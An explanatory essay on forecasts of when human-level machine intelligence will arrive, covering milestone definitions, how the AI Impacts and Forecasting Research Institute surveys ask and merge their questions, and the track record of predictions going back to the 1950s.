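# When human-level machine intelligence will arrive, and whether automated programming could bring it sooner

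## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is written down

Human-level machine intelligence broadly means machines that match people across nearly all intellectual work. For more than half a century, experts have estimated when it will arrive, and "ten to thirty years" is a common answer. Because computers can now write programs, some researchers expect it at the early end of that range or sooner. A date means little unless the forecaster says what has to happen by then, and forecasters have used very different criteria.

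### The milestones

The strictest definitions come from the largest surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to disregard work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider when such machines would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted them.

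Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about full automation of labor. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor arrives when this holds for every occupation. Here too, only feasibility matters. Respondents put full automation of labor decades later than machines that beat people at every task, even though the two milestones look like nearly the same event. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every job. Grace and colleagues could not settle the reasons for the gap.

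The abbreviation HLMI also has an older and weaker meaning. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser put numbers on that definition. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that different thresholds suit different purposes. Someone worried about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost, and someone worried about losing control of AI might look only at a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at any cost.

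Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a precise one. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues in 2025, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor and be on sale. The institute's panelists forecast the year when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, so their answers include any delay in recognizing it.

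The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development, and its main milestones are stages in that process. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

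Those descriptions are hard to check, so the AI Futures Project also has more specific definitions. An Automated Coder, using 5% of a company's computing power, would get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also meet that condition and, with another 1% of the computing power, supply as much "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) as a staff in which every researcher was as good as the best one. A TED-AI, given three months and the resources of a large technology company, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

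The table runs from the least demanding milestone to the most demanding.

| Milestone | Work the machines must do | Standard they must reach | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All coding at a leading AI company | The company's human coders | 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | That coding and the company's AI research | The world's best researchers | 5% for coding, 1% for research taste |
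| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional | Five times the human cost |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The top human experts | No price limit, but a limit on computing power |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, manual ones included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |
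| HLMI in the large surveys | Every task, manual ones included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |

Only parts of this order are strict. Every Superhuman AI Researcher is an Automated Coder by definition, but an AI could equal the best AI researchers before or after it passes the 90th percentile in law and accounting. TED-AI requires more skill than the institute's AGI, but it could still come first, because the institute's milestone involves a product on sale and a company could keep a TED-AI inside its own laboratory. Full automation of labor and HLMI are at the bottom of the table because they include surgery, truck driving and house wiring, and because they require machines to do the work for less money than people.

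*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes three dates that forecasters often treat as one. The first is when a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is when people have built it into widely used products and work routines. The third is when it measurably changes productivity, employment or national security. After the first factories adopted electricity, American manufacturing took two to four decades to show gains across the whole sector, although software can spread much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

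Most of the milestones in the table concern when a capability first exists. The RAND report, whose prose was mostly drafted by language models, says full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey's wording excludes deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake.

### A spread of probability over years

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. In the large surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. The year paired with 10% is the 10th percentile, and the year paired with 50% is the median. Similarly, the 25th percentile is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 25% chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a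 forecaster expects the true figure to fall below her 25th percentile in only a quarter of cases.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster writes down the invented numbers in the middle column below.

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Chance, if it arrives by 2100 at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 31% |
| 2040 | 40% | 50% |
| 2045 | 50% | 62.5% |
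| 2070 | 75% | 94% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

Her 10th percentile is 2030, her 25th is 2034 and her median is 2045. She has no 90th percentile in this century, because she sees a 20% chance that the milestone will not arrive by 2100. If 2034 passes without it, that does not prove her wrong, since she gave that outcome a 75% chance.

The median also differs from the most likely year. This forecaster puts 15 percentage points on the four years from 2031 to 2034, almost 4 points a year, but only 2 points a year on 2041 to 2045. Her most likely years come a decade before her median because a long tail of late dates makes the median later. The gap was smaller for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead forecaster of a scenario called AI 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he had moved his median to 2028 by the time of publication, but 2027 was still his most likely year.

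Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the invented one. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after his median. He has since moved his dates earlier, but the shape is typical, because an event can come much later than expected but only a little sooner.

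The right-hand column of the table is a conditional forecast, which assumes that something else is true, in this case that the milestone arrives by 2100. Each figure is the number in the middle column divided by 80%. This moves the median from 2045 to 2040, although the forecaster has not changed her mind.

This matters for reading published dates. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. It would be a mistake to read 2050 as an even chance. Half of 80% is 40%, and an even chance comes only some years later. (The sum is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same expert.)

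Some forecasts also depend on less visible conditions. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt human science, but they gave no such instruction for full automation of labor. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* apply only if AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, and the group's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies chose to hold AI back, a later arrival would not show that either set of forecasts was wrong.

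### Three meanings of "lower end"

People who say that automated programming could bring the date to the lower end of the range may mean any of three things.

They may mean an early percentile of one person's forecast. For the invented forecaster, that is 2030, the year by which she gives human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving. That 10% already includes the futures in which progress is unusually fast, and automated programming may be one reason she chose 10% rather than 2%. Anyone who then moves her date earlier because of automated programming risks counting it twice.

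An early date may come from the earliest forecasters in a group, who disagree with their colleagues and hold that date as their central expectation. A chart can easily hide the difference between this kind of disagreement and each forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues plot the 10th and 25th percentiles of their experts' medians and warn that the resulting bands are not confidence intervals, because they show how far experts differ from one another and leave out how unsure each of them is. Both kinds of spread are large. Across the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation lay within individual forecasts and 51% between forecasters.

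Or they may mean about ten years from now, the low end of "ten to thirty". That date moves as time passes, from 2026 for a forecast made in 2016 to 2036 for one made in 2026. The choice of ten years may also be partly habit. Muehlhauser suggested that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years feels like the soonest answer they can reasonably give.

One set of answers from the 2023 survey illustrates all three meanings of "lower end". In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw responses of participants who were asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years. The median answer was 10%, and the 85th percentile answer was 50%. The year 2033 was therefore the 10th percentile of a typical respondent's forecast, the median forecast of a respondent who expected HLMI sooner than most, and the end of the period that everyone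 was asked about. The rest of this account notes which meaning applies wherever "lower end" appears.

### Two arguments from automated programming

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program that meets a specification. The specification states what the program must do, and can be written as logic, examples, tests or ordinary language. There are two different arguments that program synthesis could bring human-level machine intelligence sooner.

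One way automated programming could bring human-level machine intelligence sooner is by searching for it directly. A machine intelligence that runs on a computer is a program, so it is among the programs that a computer could construct. If people could write a specification that only a generally intelligent program would meet, and a computer could search well enough to find such a program, the search would produce human-level machine intelligence without anyone first working out how such intelligence functions.

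The other argument is that automated programming could speed up AI research itself. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and repairing code. If machines take over that work, researchers can run their experiments sooner, the experiments lead to better AI systems, and those systems take over more of the research, eventually including the choice of experiments. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were asked to judge a strong version of this argument, in which the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the same reasoning to the milestones above. He expects TED-AI to follow quickly after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company that has the latter can use it to build better AI. In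 a milder version, people stay in charge of the research and AI makes them faster, so the date comes sooner by a smaller amount.

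## How surveys of experts arrive at a date

Arguments that automated programming will bring human-level machine intelligence sooner need a starting date, which often comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the survey with various collaborators since 2016. The survey's best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The surveyors calculated that year from many short answers, and other defensible calculations from the same survey put the date decades later.

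### Who answers

For its surveys, AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents almost quadrupled.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
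| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Fewer people forecast any one date than respond to the survey, because AI Impacts keeps the survey short by asking only a random subset of respondents many of its questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labor.

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. To see whether chance could explain the jump, Grace and colleagues compared the years that respondents in the two rounds had named for a 50% probability. They used Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur about one time in ten thousand. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less,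 from 2029 to 2027.

The larger sample also narrowed the error band around the average forecast. A narrow band means that the surveyors know the average more exactly, though readers can easily mistake it for agreement. Individual respondents were about as far apart as before.

These answers are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied that July that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

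### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two question forms, both of which produce three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get fixed years and give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps the same form throughout the survey.

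Both forms are meant to measure the same belief, so someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" on one and "50%" on the other. But the two halves of the sample gave very different answers. In Adamczewski's analysis of the raw 2023 answers, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

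The same thing happened with single occupations. When asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Others were asked how likely this was by 2043, and their median answer was 50%, so roughly half of them thought it would probably take longer.

Grace and colleagues turned the HLMI answers into curves and merged them. The median was 17 years after 2023, or 2040, for respondents given fixed probabilities, and 34 years after, or 2057, for those given fixed years. Respondents did not choose which form they received, so a difference of opinion between the two halves probably does not explain the gap. The wording of the question moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift for which the 2023 survey became known.

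The shift is still real, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was closer than the combined 2022 forecast, which put HLMI 37 years away. Comparisons between rounds are fairly reliable because AI Impacts combines the two question forms every time, and the fixed-years form has produced later dates in all three surveys. The published date of 2047 is much less reliable, because it blends the two forms and nobody has shown that either one reveals what researchers really believe.

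### From three points to a curve

Each respondent's answers provide only three points, so the surveyors fit a curve to them to estimate the probabilities for the years in between. They use the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, which gives no probability to the past and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis.

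A gamma curve is set by two numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. The surveyors therefore choose the curve with the smallest total error. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for three years and the curve gives q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the same years, the error is (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)².

Adamczewski objects to this formula because it treats equal gaps as equally serious wherever they fall. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The formula counts that as no worse than turning 50% into 60%, even though the curve reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. He replaces the formula with the log loss, which adds up −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. The log loss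 heavily penalizes curves that give probabilities near 0% or 100% when the respondent did not.

He informally estimates that the original method fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. When he instead used curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly, the merged forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the bad ones had little effect on the total. So the flaw in the curve fitting barely changes the published dates.

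More important for interpreting the result, a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually. A respondent who thinks machines may never match people at everything cannot express that view on the fixed-probabilities form, which requires a number of years for a 90% chance. The median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but some people wrote such enormous numbers that the mean was about 457,000 years.

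### Merging the curves

The last step combines many curves into one, and the choice of rule greatly affects the result. Suppose three people estimate the chance of HLMI by 2040 and answer 90%, 30% and 2%. The mean is 41% and the median is 30%. If the most doubtful person had answered 0.2%, a tenth of the original estimate, the mean would fall only to 40% and the median would stay at 30%.

Some statisticians would prefer to use the geometric mean of odds, which reflects the change. This rule converts each probability to odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1, multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root (for three people) and converts the result back to a probability. Answers of 90%, 30% and 2% give 30%, and replacing 2% with 0.2% lowers the result to about 17%. The rule makes sense if people who give extreme probabilities have good reasons for them. It doesn't work for the survey as it stands,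 because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% reduces the group's figure to zero however confident everyone else is.

Averaging years instead of probabilities fails for a different reason. A forecast date can't be earlier than the present, but it can be any distance in the future. In the fixed-probabilities group, a few people named very remote dates, which raised the mean answer for an even chance of HLMI to 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

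Grace and colleagues take the mean of respondents' probabilities for each future year and find the year when it reaches 50%. Adamczewski uses the median instead. In the early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. In later years, a minority still gives low probabilities, which pulls the mean below the median.

The effect is strongest at the early percentiles. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the mean answer was 18%, nearly double the median of 10%. So the headline "10% by 2027" does not necessarily mean that a typical researcher saw a 10% chance, because the mean would also be 10% if one researcher in ten were certain and the other nine had ruled it out. Judging how seriously the field takes very early dates requires the spread of the answers as well as their average.

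Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labor, because he considers them two wordings of one question. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the labor answers to give the two sets equal weight. The table compares his result with the one from the surveyors' method.

| Answers merged | Rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
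| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His median for labor under the old method is 2110, where the published paper has 2116.)

The combined median of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047, but it is not obviously a better estimate. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. He chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether one merges years or probabilities. He is moderately confident about pooling the two questions. He also chose to weight them equally. If he had counted every answer once instead, the more numerous HLMI answers would have made the date earlier.

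His more useful change is to show how widely the respondents differ. The middle half of the experts gave automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. When he tried to draw a band holding 95% of the respondents, it covered almost the whole chart.

### Tasks and jobs, 69 years apart

HLMI and full automation of labor are nearly the same event, yet the median forecasts in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey, so it cannot be an accident of one sample.

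Part of the explanation may be what respondents had just been thinking about. Before asking about full automation of labor, AI Impacts asked them when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Respondents therefore forecast the automation of every occupation with a particular hard-to-automate job in mind, perhaps therapist or plumber. People answering about HLMI had only the phrase "every task" to consider, which may have made it easier to be optimistic about an early date.

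Grace and colleagues mention this sequence of questions as a possible cause, along with the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, which only the HLMI respondents saw. The instruction seems unlikely to explain much of the 69-year gap, since respondents who didn't see it would have to expect a very serious disruption of science to add that many years. An experiment could test the effect of the sequence by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before dating HLMI. If their dates moved toward 2116, the order of the questions would be the likely cause.

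The surveyors also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone has worked on computer vision for ten years and thinks the field covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another twenty years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for labor.

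This calculation supports the HLMI date less than it seems to, because it concerns each respondent's own area, and machines will match people at everything only when the slowest area is finished. Researchers may also know their own area's successes better than the work that remains. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a constant speed, and 60% of the 2023 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said the first half.

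When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave to full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, he found two large groups, one near zero and one near certainty. An average of 50% in such a sample mostly reflects a split between many researchers who expect full automation well before 2116 and many who expect it long after, rather than a shared belief that the odds are even. The HLMI answers are also lopsided, but they never split into two groups in this way.

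Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey, and seven of them reported a date for HLMI or for labor. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits how people usually quote the survey, as though its finding were that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047".

A single date from the survey therefore depends on at least three choices unrelated to AI: whether the question mentions tasks or jobs, whether it fixes the years or the probabilities, and how the analyst merges the answers. Some of the disagreement in the results may come from differences between questions rather than between people. Adamczewski remarks in a footnote that a purist could call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, because similar people give such different answers to slightly different questions. Changes between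 survey rounds are more informative, as long as the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the HLMI and labor medians both moved earlier, as did the forecasts for all four named occupations.

Of those four occupations, only AI researcher also got an earlier date than it did in 2016. This occupation matters most for the argument that automated programming will speed up AI research. The median respondent gave the strong version of that argument, in which progress becomes more than ten times faster, an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct. But AI Impacts asked about an acceleration after HLMI, so a respondent could think it very likely and still expect programming tools to do little to bring HLMI closer.

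### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month and plans to do so for three years. AI Impacts surveys a new sample in each round, so changes between its rounds may partly come from differences in who replied. The institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in the technology industry. The institute also puts many of the same questions to the general public and to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

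Each monthly wave has its own theme, such as robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, or AI research and development, but some questions are repeated. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of inventions by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The institute reports that by the April and May 2026 wave, both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact than they had nine months before. Because the institute surveyed the same panel both times, this is better evidence that people changed their minds than a comparison of two separate samples would be.

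A panel can also forecast things that nobody measures, but this caused trouble in the panel's first report. The institute had described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress, and wanted to know how likely panelists thought each one was. Because no official statistic will show which scenario came true, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the report presented this predicted share as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

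Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that these are different quantities. One panelist might be sure that 23 of every 100 colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and the rest will choose something slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would enter 23%, but the first sees no chance that most colleagues will call the progress rapid, while the second sees a 23% chance. We can't tell from the number alone which of them a typical expert resembles.

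Because panelists choose the "closest match," they may pick a scenario when only some of its details have come true, if the alternatives fit even less well. Critics also complained that the panel's baseline scenario contained contested predictions, including some about household robots, so anyone who expected less than the baseline had no good option.

The institute accepted the point about probability and changed the wording in both its report and its forum post. According to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The figure did not change, but quoting it as "experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress" repeats the error.

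The 2026 question about AGI also asks respondents to predict their colleagues' opinions, but it avoids the worst of this problem by setting a threshold. More than half the panel must agree, which is a single event with a definite date.

### Selection and skill

The most common complaint about the large surveys is that most people invited don't respond. With a response rate of 15%, the views of the 85% who didn't reply could matter more than those of everyone who did. If respondents on average give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the others would have said 40%, the true average for the field is 41.5%.

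Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. They also found that respondents from the two original conferences held similar opinions to those from the venues added in 2023. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they cannot rule out that people who think a great deal about the future of AI are more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not respond.

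The make-up of the sample affects the date. In all three surveys, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A larger share of replies from either group would therefore change the median even if no one had changed their mind. AI Impacts also selects invitees by their publications, so it does not invite engineers at leading AI companies who published nothing in the qualifying period, however much they know about their companies' newest systems.

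One way to test for selection is to compare the survey with other groups' forecasts. Grace and colleagues list several from around the time of their survey. In 2023 the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2039, and a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety gave 2043. Those dates are close to the survey's 2047 for HLMI, and none of the forecasts based on judgment alone is near its 2116 for labor. But the groups were forecasting somewhat different milestones and had read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts of the same milestone would be.

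Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might be bad at predicting when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Building AI systems and forecasting their progress are separate skills, and few people get useful feedback on forecasts that run for decades. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and that nobody should treat the results as a reliable guide to the truth. They argue that people who work on a technology and know its history can make educated guesses about its future, and that those guesses are one piece of evidence among several.

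One way to try to improve a panel's forecasts is to include superforecasters, but their recent record with AI is discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts of an event that may be decades off, and people who underestimated recent progress could still be right about when the last occupation will be automated. Still, the result suggests that skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to AI less well than one might hope, and that knowledge of the field helps somewhat.

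## Where "ten to thirty years" comes from, and how earlier predictions fared

"Ten to thirty years" has no single known origin. It probably comes from people who publish predictions about AI, who have favored dates that far ahead since the late 1950s. The range fits expert polls less well, because most of their medians are more than thirty years ahead.

### Early predictions

The oldest close match is from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. His guess applied only if people built such a machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off explosive growth in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later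 than the date he gave in 1962.

Muehlhauser (2016) read Good's guesses and many others in their original context for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*. Some famous predictions turned out to be weaker than their reputation suggests. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the remark to 1965, as is usual, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs in which machines had the least advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether he was predicting anything like HLMI.

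Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Writers more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky supposedly said that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years.

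Most of these forecasters gave a number without showing how they reached it. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) instead divided the path into stages and estimated how long each would take. He thought a general theory of problem solving would most likely take 2 to 25 years, though it might take 50. Machines that could usefully improve themselves and read English might follow five or ten years later. Machines with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science would then take "only a few years more". If "a few" means three, the likely total is 10 to 38 years, which gives a date between 1995 and 2023.

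Solomonoff also worked out what would happen once such machines joined in computer research, which makes his paper an early mathematical version of the argument that AI will speed up its own development. Let c be the size of the computer science community, machines included, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers, as a fraction of the starting price of enough machines to match the human community. Then dc/dt = Rx. He assumed that a larger community improves computers faster, so d(ln x)/dt = Ac, and chose A so that people alone would double x every four years. Together these give

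dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

In Solomonoff's equations, growth depends on the square of c, so the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time, about 11 years when R is 0.1. He took this infinity to mean that the equations fail near that point, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth. The 11 years begin only when machines that match the whole community are affordable to build, so this feedback could not bring the first human-level machine sooner.

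In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He mentioned Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To be less vague than they had been, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is 12 to 37 years ahead. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

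### How far ahead people place the date

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 published predictions of human-level AI to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

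From the similarity of the two groups, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predict AI no better than anyone else. That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the column they used apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong later recounted the predictions by the forecasters' actual backgrounds:

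| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but differ a great deal. AGI researchers and futurists made many of the predictions in the cluster, while only about a quarter of the predictions by other AI researchers fall in it.

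Even among enthusiasts, the cluster may reflect who publishes more than what people believe. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to predict it publicly. The forecasters also knew one another. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of a similar collection of predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of the same group may have repeated a number they heard from each other, in which case twenty predictions provide much less evidence than twenty independent judgments would.

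Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had been made about as far in advance as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction made in 2000 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012. The failed predictions therefore include few long-range ones from recent decades.

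### What the polls found

Polls also include people who would never volunteer a prediction. The earliest known poll, in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and warned that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. In Muehlhauser's account, 27% of respondents expected such computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The median respondent chose the 50-year option, so Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their field.

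The next polls came more than thirty years later. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

A poll at a 2009 conference on AGI produced much earlier dates. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported that the 21 participants strongly disagreed about the timing and even the order of the milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance of reaching them were 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade pupil, 2040 for passing as human in conversation and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. In an earlier magazine article about the same poll, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported that most respondents doubted that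 even $100 billion a year would help much. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. The combined median date for a 50% chance of machines that can do most professions was 2040, about 27 years ahead. But 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI and its impacts, whose median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both Greek AI researchers and the most cited authors in the field. The combined date is therefore early partly because the AGI conference attendees replied at a much higher rate, 65% against 29% for the most cited authors.

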